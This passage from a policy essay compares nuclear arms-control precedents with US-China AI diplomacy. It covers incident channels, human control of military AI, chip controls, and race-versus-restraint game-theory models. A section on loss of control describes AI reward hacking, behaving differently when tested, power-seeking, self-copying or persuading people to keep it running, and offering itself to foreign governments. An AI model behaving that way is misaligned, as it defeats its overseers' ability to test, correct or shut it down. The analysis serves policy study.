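Snidal points out that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. This helps explain why the bargain was possible, since both superpowers wanted to stay ahead of the same outsiders on proliferation. In 1977 the Soviet Union even told the United States that one of these outsiders, South Africa, seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from Washington and other governments helped stop the test.

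India refused to sign the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. Its complaint was fair, because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked the rest to forgo them in return for a vague promise. But the countries without weapons also gained from the treaty, since each had some assurance that its neighbours would not get the bomb either. Since 1968, only three more countries have tested one (India, Pakistan and North Korea), though Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons too. The treaty is not the only reason the number has stayed so far below Kennedy's warning, because many countries relied on a superpower to protect them and had less need for a bomb of their own.

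The bargain still depends on how the great powers treat each other. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race among the United States, China and Russia would erode non-proliferation. Harvard's Belfer Center also sees growing hostility between those powers as adding strain to the NPT. The superpowers could leave their own rivalry out of the treaty in 1968, but other governments never fully accepted this and may lose patience if the arsenals grow again.

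### Locks on nuclear weapons

An army officer who went mad, or a terrorist who stole a warhead, might start a nuclear war that no government had chosen. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code from higher command.

Locks on both American and Soviet weapons protected Americans, because a missile launched by a Soviet officer against orders would do as much damage as one launched by the Kremlin. American officials therefore wanted the Soviet government to know about the idea. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, and American scientists discussed the subject with Soviet colleagues. The United States shared the general principle and its reasons for adopting the locks, but not the detailed designs.

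Washington could share this information without asking for anything in return, because it would be safer if Moscow used it and no worse off if Moscow ignored it. The Soviet leadership also had good reason to want control over its own officers, so neither government needed to verify that the other had installed anything.

It is hard to tell how much the American explanations changed Soviet practice, since Moscow guarded its weapons closely in any case. In 1971 the two governments formalized their common interest by agreeing to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and to notify each other at once of an accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each government decided for itself what its safeguards should be.

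The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines such cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that wanting to make a rival safer is often not enough, because some safety technologies are harder to share than others. A government can explain a simple lock in general terms, but a more complex system requires engineers from both countries to work together, since much of what they know is practical skill that can't be written in a manual. These meetings may reveal how the weapons themselves work.

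Chinese weapons scientists sought American help with nuclear locks in the 1990s, but Washington did not provide it. By then the locks were more sophisticated and more closely connected to warhead design, so sharing them could have revealed more. Political distrust after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage also made Washington less willing to help.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the history of PALs that contact between experts makes later cooperation easier, but applies the same caution about sharing capability to AI. There may also be a drawback even when no secrets leak, because a government that trusts its locks may feel able to station weapons closer to the front or keep them readier to fire. The locks then add a little to its military power, although for the United States in the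 1960s this drawback was probably small compared with the benefit of a lower risk of accidental war.

### Nuclear war as the common enemy

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it came and reduce the cost of preparing for it. On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union could be enemies and still have a common interest in avoiding a war that neither wanted.

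Schelling was particularly worried about a war that began out of fear. Suppose each government prefers peace to any war but would rather strike first than be struck first. Let *a* be its loss if it strikes first, *b* its larger loss if the other side does, and *q* its estimate of the probability that the other side is about to strike. If it waits, it can expect to lose *qb*. It will strike first if

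q > a/b

Suppose *b* is 100. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles and reduce the attacker's own loss to 60, the government will attack once it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. If the enemy has hidden its missiles in submarines, striking first might reduce the loss only to 95, and the government will wait unless it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 95 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how both countries can become safer without scrapping any missiles.

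This is why Schelling and Halperin did not equate arms control with disarmament. They thought some weapons made war less likely, and that a rival's submarines could be good for both sides if they made the rival's leaders less nervous. Better communication could help by keeping *q* low. The superpowers agreed on two measures that did not limit the size of a navy or an arsenal. They set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow after coming close to war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea.

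The Palme Commission, an independent group chaired by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, proposed going well beyond these precautions. Its members included Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State, and Georgi Arbatov, an adviser to the Soviet leadership. Its 1982 report, *Common Security*, argued that neither side could win a nuclear war, so neither could make itself secure by making the other insecure. The commission's proposals included a complete ban on nuclear tests and a zone in central Europe free of battlefield nuclear weapons.

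Critics replied that the superpowers did not behave as if they had a common enemy. The historian Richard Pipes argued in 1977 that Soviet military doctrine aimed to fight and win a nuclear war, whatever Western theorists thought about mutual deterrence. American policy gave Soviet critics similar grounds for suspicion. Both countries built accurate missiles with multiple warheads that could threaten the other's missiles in their silos. These weapons made a first strike more tempting and raised the danger Schelling and Halperin had wanted to reduce.

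Schelling did much to explain how a government could use the shared fear of nuclear war to put pressure on its rival. If both sides would lose everything in a war, the one that seemed more willing to risk it might force the other to back down. Nuclear deterrence also depended on the danger remaining real, because a threat that could never lead to war would not frighten anyone. Governments could remove some of the ways a war might start by mistake, but they did not want to remove the risk altogether.

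Common security had its greatest influence under Gorbachev, who adopted much of its language. In November 1985 he and President Ronald Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles.

The declaration was one of several causes. The Soviet economy was struggling, and some Americans credit Reagan's military build-up with persuading Moscow to negotiate. Still, Soviet and American leaders had known for decades that a nuclear war would destroy both countries, and for most of that time their arsenals grew. That knowledge was enough for them to set up a hotline, but eliminating missiles also required a change in what each government thought the other intended.

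### Leaving the contest alone

In these cases, the two governments agreed most easily when they could reduce the hazard without limiting their military competition. A lock made an unauthorized launch less likely without weakening the army that owned the missile. An underground test produced much less fallout, and designers could still use it to check whether their warhead worked. The ban on biological weapons went much further by requiring the Soviet Union to give up the capability itself, which it secretly refused to do.

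As with acid rain, it mattered less who had created the danger. Fallout came entirely from the superpowers' bombs, yet they found it easier to deal with than hidden stocks of a natural virus. The NPT falls in between, since the rivals limited their freedom to arm allies with nuclear weapons but placed most of the burden on countries that had none.

Five well-known cases are a small sample, and the ABM Treaty shows that rivals can sometimes limit the contest as well. Separating out a hazard also sometimes changed the larger danger, as the effects of underground testing and the end of smallpox vaccination show.

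Cooperation on a separable danger can also fail when relations are bad enough. China and the United States opened a centre outside Beijing in 2016 to improve the security of nuclear materials, which neither wants terrorists to steal. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed their official work on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 to continue unofficial talks.

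## What Washington and Beijing treat as shared in AI

Official talks on AI have made more progress than those on nuclear security. In November 2023 President Biden and President Xi agreed to begin the AI talks, and officials met in Switzerland the following May. By the end of November 2026 the two governments had set up a dialogue, promised a channel for reporting incidents to each other, and reached two understandings about keeping humans in charge of weapons, but none of these steps limits what either country may build.

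The two governments treat some dangers from AI as more shared than others. *Misuse by third parties* is harm that criminals, terrorists or others outside both governments' control cause with AI. *Military use* is the two armed forces' own use of AI. *A rival's lead* is the danger each government sees in the other getting ahead. The five questions from the first section have quite different answers for each danger.

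| | Misuse by third parties | Military use | A rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it come from the rivals' own activity? | Partly: outsiders do the harm, often with American or Chinese models | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give one side power over the other? | Very little | Yes | Yes, and that is the danger |
| Does it strike both, whoever causes it? | Yes | It could, if a mistake started a war | No |
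| Is the remedy added or given up? | Mostly added | Given up: some speed | Given up: capability |
| Does cooperating reveal secrets? | Some | Many, if anyone checks | Many |
| What have the governments agreed? | A dialogue and an incident channel | Human control of nuclear weapons and of major military action | Nothing |

### One agreement under two names

The dialogue began among trade negotiators. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and discussed a channel for concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026), from the Chinese state radio station 总台环球资讯广播, calls the exchange the first on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. Xi arrived in Washington three days after the meeting.

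Both governments published the result of his visit, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, with another exchange to follow by November. The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI". Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the official Chinese list of eight points, places AI seventh, after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

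The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry was more careful, saying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence".

The different names matter less than the lack of agreed definitions. A reader could take "SI incidents" to cover every chatbot or only systems that do not yet exist. The Chinese analyst Liu Chong has proposed a shared vocabulary for AI risks. That would be more useful in practice than a shared name, because an official who receives an alert has to know what the sender means by "incident".

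Neither text defines one. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) notes that the White House also did not name the agencies that would run the channel.

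Specialists who spoke to VOA disagreed about where to set the threshold for an alert. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more alerts, since an agent can enter a system without harming anyone. Each government would also learn more about what the other country's newest models can do.

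Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that if either affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, both countries' leaders should learn of it quickly.

A government can report only what it knows about, and private companies run most of the advanced models. Triolo therefore thinks each country would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments could then agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to the channel. The 1971 nuclear accident agreement was simpler to carry out because both governments knew what a nuclear accident was and their own forces held all the weapons.

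The government that receives an alert also has to believe it. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers by mistake. Washington would want to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack, but it would say the same if somebody had. The agent's activity logs might reveal whether anyone had ordered it, but Chinese engineers would also learn from them how the agent worked. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspection, although here the government that owns the logs can choose which ones to hand over.

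Even a channel that carries little information could be worth having. In Schelling's account of wars that begin out of fear, a message helps if it makes the other side slightly less sure that an attack has begun. The two armed forces are working on something similar and, according to Xinhua, agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible.

Opinions differ on how much further the talks can go. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and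 what it can do about them at home.

Beijing says it wants a broader agenda than Bessent's. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He linked this to Xi's plan for reforming global governance, so the proposal would also increase China's influence over international rules. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", besides exchanging testing methods and alerts.

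### Criminals with somebody else's model

Misuse by third parties is the closest of the three dangers to an external hazard. A gang that blackmails hospitals gives neither government leverage over the other, and it can target victims in either country. Talk of a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors began in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing. According to Arab48, Bessent said before the September summit that the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including cyberattacks by non-state actors.

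The two governments already cooperate against other kinds of criminals. The Chinese list of September's results includes several drug cases that the two countries' police had recently solved together, with dozens of suspects arrested across both countries. In Shenzhen, Xi said that joint work against telephone and online fraud had also produced results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AI will probably make such fraud easier, so some of the cooperation needed may be ordinary police work.

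Keeping the models themselves from criminals is harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers only a partial precedent, because governments owned nuclear weapons and kept them under guard, whereas companies sell the public access to AI. Several leading Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Nobody can recall downloaded copies or force users to keep the safeguards.

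Because criminals can use whichever model is easiest to get, protection is close to a weakest-link good. As an invented example, suppose they have a 40 per cent chance of getting a dangerous model from American developers and the same chance of getting one from Chinese developers. If the two chances are independent, they have a 64 per cent chance of getting one from at least one country. The table shows what happens if better safeguards reduce a country's figure to 10 per cent.

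| | China at 40% | China at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **United States at 40%** | 64% | 46% |
| **United States at 10%** | 46% | 19% |

Either country can reduce the danger by 18 points on its own. If the other has already acted, the same effort reduces it by 27. Each therefore has a reason to start alone and a stronger reason to continue if the other joins, which makes this an easier problem than arms control.

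The remedy would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, however. An American company that sells access to its models over the internet can add safeguards and keep its customers. A Chinese company that publishes its models would have to stop publishing the most dangerous ones, and would lose one of its best ways of winning users abroad. China would then be giving something up, and Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington had chosen the remedy for that reason.

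Bessent has made that suspicion more likely. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, he warned of a rapid increase in foreign AI models that were "predominantly Chinese" and said that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, Epoch Times).

This can't be true of every attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on OpenAI's models, although Bessent may have meant only attacks that somebody intended. He also did not distinguish between attacks by the Chinese state and attacks by criminals who had downloaded a Chinese model. The two governments face a common enemy only in the second case, and investigators may be able to identify the model used in an attack without learning who used it.

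Beijing regularly accuses American agencies of hacking Chinese networks, and Washington makes similar accusations against Beijing. Either government might therefore hesitate to report a criminal attack through the channel, since the report could look like an admission or an accusation.

Bessent's remedy was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier" and so provide the best defence. Better American models may well help find and close security gaps. But only one side can lead, so on this view even protection against criminals becomes a reason to race.

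### A human in the decision

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the agreement Bessent described covers a wider range of operations than the 2024 statement.

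Each side gives up the option of letting machines start a major attack, on the understanding that the other does too. This mutual restraint is narrow because it leaves both free to develop military AI, use it in planning and let it recommend targets.

Much about the understanding remains unclear, including whether both governments would describe it the same way. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military AI. Xinhua reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than as something agreed. The agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for relations in general.

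Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" at a press conference but did not give the detail Bessent did. The White House had not published its own account of the meeting when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* summarized it, and Frudd received no answer when The Epoch Times asked for more information.

The leaders could have put the understanding in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence about nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence was four decades old and needed little negotiation, whereas a sentence about AI would have required them to agree on what it meant.

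The two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major under the agreement and how much human participation is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a long list of computer-generated targets is involved but may have decided very little.

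Neither government has explained how anyone would verify the pledge. It limits how the two armed forces use AI rather than what they build, as Vaynman and Volpe suggested. But a violation might stay hidden even after the damage is done, because a missile flies the same way whether a person or a program ordered the launch. Records from the command system could show who approved an attack, but no army would willingly let its rival read them.

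An agreement that nobody can verify may still hold if each side has its own reasons to keep it, as with the locks on nuclear weapons. A simple model shows when this is likely. Let *m* be the loss a government expects from a machine's mistakes if no human has to approve its actions. Let *s* be the loss from waiting for a human if the rival also waits, and *t* the loss if the rival does not wait. *t* is larger than *s* because the faster side may strike first.

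- If *m* is greater than *t*, the government will keep a human in charge whatever its rival does.
- If *m* is less than *s*, it will leave the decision to the machine whatever its rival does.
- If *m* lies between *s* and *t*, it will wait for a human only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, as in the stag hunt.

Nuclear weapons probably belong in the first group. A mistaken launch would be so disastrous that no sensible leader would hand the decision to AI just to save a few minutes, which may be why the 2024 statement was fairly easy to make. A defensive gun that has seconds to shoot down a drone more likely belongs in the second group, and the word "major" presumably excludes it.

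The pledge can make the most difference in the third group. If *m* is 5, *s* is 2 and *t* is 8, a government will wait for a human if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be waiting too. Inspection could raise that estimate, but without it the estimate depends on what each government believes about the other. A televised remark by one side's finance minister is unlikely to change the estimate much, although it may be a start.

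The interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could work with China to limit military AI while trying to win the race. He replied that these were "two very different" matters. He said the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, but the view that no major operation should begin without human involvement had "nothing to do with competition."

Bessent is largely right about nuclear weapons. A president can insist on personally deciding whether to use them and still buy every chip available. In fast conventional fighting or cyberwar, waiting for a human slows the response, and speed is one of the main things armed forces want from AI. There the pledge would limit part of what the two militaries are competing for, so they would have more reason to interpret it loosely.

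American military plans fit either reading. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI, but Frudd reports that Congress has not passed them. Such a law would reassure Beijing more than the present understanding does, because Chinese officials could read it and an administration could not quietly abandon it.

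### Whoever wins

The two governments have not agreed to anything that would reduce the danger each sees in the other's lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

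China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. But the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips. Both leaders seem to have preferred to keep the dispute out of a friendly conversation.

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters the day after the meeting. "Remember that." If he is right, Grieco's formula shows why the two governments could not bargain over the lead. When a deal changes nothing except who is ahead, one side gains exactly what the other loses. In that case W = −V, and the value of the deal to a state becomes

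U = V(1 + 2k)

If V is negative, U is negative for any value of *k*. The side that would lose ground therefore refuses even if it does not care about relative gains. A deal becomes possible only if it also gives both sides something, such as a lower risk of accidents, that the side losing ground values more than its old position.

American policy on chips is explicitly about the gap between what American and Chinese developers can get. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, which a Reuters report in The Straits Times describes as Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was the most advanced that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. Trump told Fox News that the United States might allow sales of the newer Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Apparently, Trump would accept Chinese developers having much better chips than they have now, as long as American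 developers had better ones still.

China has shown little interest in accepting this position. Bessent said there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Buying American chips would help Chinese developers today but leave them dependent on Washington's permission. By choosing the slower route of building its own, Beijing, too, seems to care about more than its immediate gain.

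Neither government has offered to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", meaning without new rules, and added, "That is China's position also." AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's more measured remarks about managing AI and keeping it under human control. At the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

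Two months later Trump said of himself and Xi, "We both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes." He would not accept rules that might "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He had earlier told the public that Beijing wanted no change. The Chinese statements do not fully support either claim about Beijing. They call for human control and cooperation against risks, but do not propose limiting how fast either country develops AI.

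Some Chinese experts go slightly further. Diao Daming of Renmin University told 总台环球资讯广播 that both countries have the ability and the responsibility to manage the pace of AI development as well as its direction. His wording closely follows Xi's, except that Xi did not mention pace. But this is a scholar's remark, and China would find it hard to accept a slower pace while it is behind, since a slowdown could preserve the American lead.

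In Washington, the people responsible for the talks are also responsible for some of the restrictions. Bessent leads US relations with China and helped create the dialogue. His Treasury Department and the National Security Council also directed and wrote the Commerce Department's November rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Even if he calls the race and the pledge separate matters, his Chinese counterparts have to discuss both with the same department.

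Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on a German investment site, cites a South China Morning Post report that lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the subjects. The trade truce runs out on 10 January, so the leaders will again have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs.

China has announced export controls of its own. From 29 December, exporters will need permission to sell certain walking robots abroad, along with their main components and software, and restrictions on some AI products may follow. Such controls would give Beijing something to offer in exchange for American chips, and could tie AI more closely to the trade negotiations in which the safety dialogue began.

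## Whether loss of control of AI threatens both sides alike

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against the intentions of those responsible for them, in ways those people cannot reliably stop. Criminal misuse, military AI and a rival's lead, by contrast, all involve people using AI against other people. If an uncontrolled system would harm Americans and Chinese alike, neither government could gain power over the other by releasing it, and in that respect the danger would resemble polio.

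### AI as a common enemy

The case for treating uncontrolled AI as a common enemy has four steps:

1. AI far more capable than humans may escape human control.
2. The harm would reach everyone, whoever built the system.
3. Winning the race to build it is therefore worth nothing.
4. Both governments should therefore hold back.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the strongest form of the claim that loss of control threatens both sides alike in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, a superintelligence built in the United States would be as deadly to Americans as one built in China.

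Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for wanting to win a race to superintelligence are also reasons to fear the race. Their version of the argument needs much less confidence about the danger, because they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They start from race advocates' assumption that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. A system that could overpower every other country's armed forces could also overpower those of the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved very quickly, because otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement would also leave engineers little time to learn how to control it.

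This is a good answer to anyone who believes in the decisive advantage. It is weaker against a government that wants AI for better drones, stronger cyber defences and faster economic growth. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say the United States could pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Whether AI would escape

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how control might fail. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for certain behaviour. The reward only approximates what the developers want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so a system may act quite differently when put to a new use. Tests may not reveal this, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they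 are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

An AI system will probably achieve more of its goal, whatever it is, if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. It might therefore seek power even without any hostility towards people. Trying to switch it off might not work, since a superintelligent system could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running.

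Each of these steps is plausible, but a government cannot work out from them how likely the outcome is. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review of the evidence by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

The political scientist James Fearon is more sceptical, and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine. Their point is fair, but it doesn't make the threat probable. Other doubts concern speed, since even a brilliant design has to pass through procurement and production, and slow change would give people more time to notice and correct a faulty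 system.

### Whether the harm would reach everyone

An AI system that killed everyone would be equally disastrous for both sides, but a smaller failure might harm one side much more than the other. If an American system escaped and shut down the American power grid, the United States would suffer most and China might end up relatively stronger. A government that expects accidents of this size has reason to be careful with its own systems, but little reason to make concessions to get its rival to be careful too.

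An escaped system might also take sides. Rendall and colleagues cite a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, that such a system could send copies of itself to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. This is speculative, but a government that received such an offer might not see the system as an enemy.

Loss of control therefore threatens both sides alike only if the failure is very large. Even then, the threat would come from a contested technology, unlike the threat from polio.

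### What victory is worth

Winning the AI race is worth nothing if catastrophe is certain. If it is only possible, the value of winning depends on the probability of catastrophe, as a simple model can show.

Suppose the United States and China can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. Victory is worth 10, defeat −10, and a catastrophe −100 to both. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each wins half the time, so the average result is 0. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if one side races and *q* the chance if both do. The payoffs are then:

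- Racing alone: 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*
- Holding back alone: −10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = −10 − 90*p*
- Both racing: 0(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = −100*q*

The payoffs are invented. The table shows how the best choice changes with the danger.

| *p* | *q* | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
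| 20% | 25% | −12 | −28 | −25 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When the risk of losing control is 5 per cent, the two governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side holds back, a government gets 4.5 on average by racing and 0 by holding back. If the other side races, it gets −5 by racing and −14.5 by holding back. Both therefore race and lose 5 on average, although both would get 0 if they held back.

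At 20 and 25 per cent, the two governments are in a stag hunt. Neither wants to race against a rival that is holding back, since it would lose 12 by doing so. But if the rival races, a government loses 25 by joining in and 28 by staying out. Holding back is the better choice as long as a government sees more than a 20 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too.

If the chance of catastrophe rises to 30 per cent when both sides race, each side does best to hold back even if its rival races, because joining the race adds more danger than the chance of winning is worth.

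Racing against a restrained rival has an expected value of 10 − 110*p*, which is negative when *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is above 10/110, or about 9 per cent. Anyone who says that winning is worth nothing is in effect claiming that the probability is at least that high. Someone who puts it at 3 per cent can agree that a catastrophe would kill both sides and still want to win.

### Governments that fear defeat more

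A government may consider defeat much worse than −10. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

Suppose defeat is worth −50, and the chances of catastrophe are 20 and 25 per cent as before. Racing alone still gives −12, so greater fear of defeat gives neither side a reason to race while the other holds back. But holding back alone now gives −60, which is worse than the −40 each side gets if both race. A government will therefore hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 62.5 per cent likely to do so, up from 20 per cent. Fear of defeat by the rival thus makes agreement harder, even between governments that both fear losing control of AI.

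Katzke and Futerman give a starker example, in which the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence exactly as bad as losing control of its own. It believes there is a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it waits. Building seems less risky, so the United States builds. Katzke and Futerman think the way out is an agreement that changes what each side expects the other to do.

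### Winning first and making it safe afterwards

Some people accept the danger of losing control of AI and conclude that the United States should race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give Washington time to work on safety at the critical moment. He argued that it could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

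In the model, this means that a single leader can work carefully while two close competitors can't. Suppose the danger is 5 per cent if one side races and 25 per cent if both do. Racing alone is worth 4.5, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint. But if the rival is racing, staying out is worth −14.5, which is better than the −25 from joining in. Each side therefore wants to race while the other gives way. Game theorists call this *chicken*, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

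In a game of chicken, each driver may expect the other to swerve. Aschenbrenner's plan works if China accepts second place, but Beijing could reason the same way and wait for Washington to stop. Rendall and colleagues add that China might go to war to prevent an American victory, and that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the right goals. A lead can provide time for safety work only if the leading country is willing to use it for that. The lead also might not last, because a rival could steal the research, as the Soviet Union stole secrets from the wartime American bomb project.

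### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The two governments might also disagree about how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose the first believes the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent whether one side races or both do, while the second believes it is 20 per cent if one races and 25 per cent if both do. The first government expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing if its rival holds back and −5 if its rival races too. In each case it does better by racing than by holding back, so it races.

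The worried government can foresee that its rival will race. It estimates its own payoff as −28 if it holds back and −25 if it races, so it races too. If it thought the danger of a two-sided race was 30 per cent, it would hold back alone and accept −28. Mutual restraint fails in both cases. More reassurance from the worried government would not help, because the confident one would race even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. The confident government would hold back only if it changed its mind about the danger or faced some penalty for racing.

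In 2024, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as an academic concern. Xi now calls for lasting human control of AI, but a government could call for that whether it put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

It is also unclear whether China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it and note that neither country has shown the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and concludes that people associated with the United States constructed almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. But in 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan doesn't establish a national policy, though an American official who already expects China to race could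 easily take it for one.

### What published models of the race add

Researchers have been modelling such races for more than a decade, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about what the competitors can see and do.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams can each gain speed by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

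Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1, so that abandoning all safety gains a team as much as the whole range of skill:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
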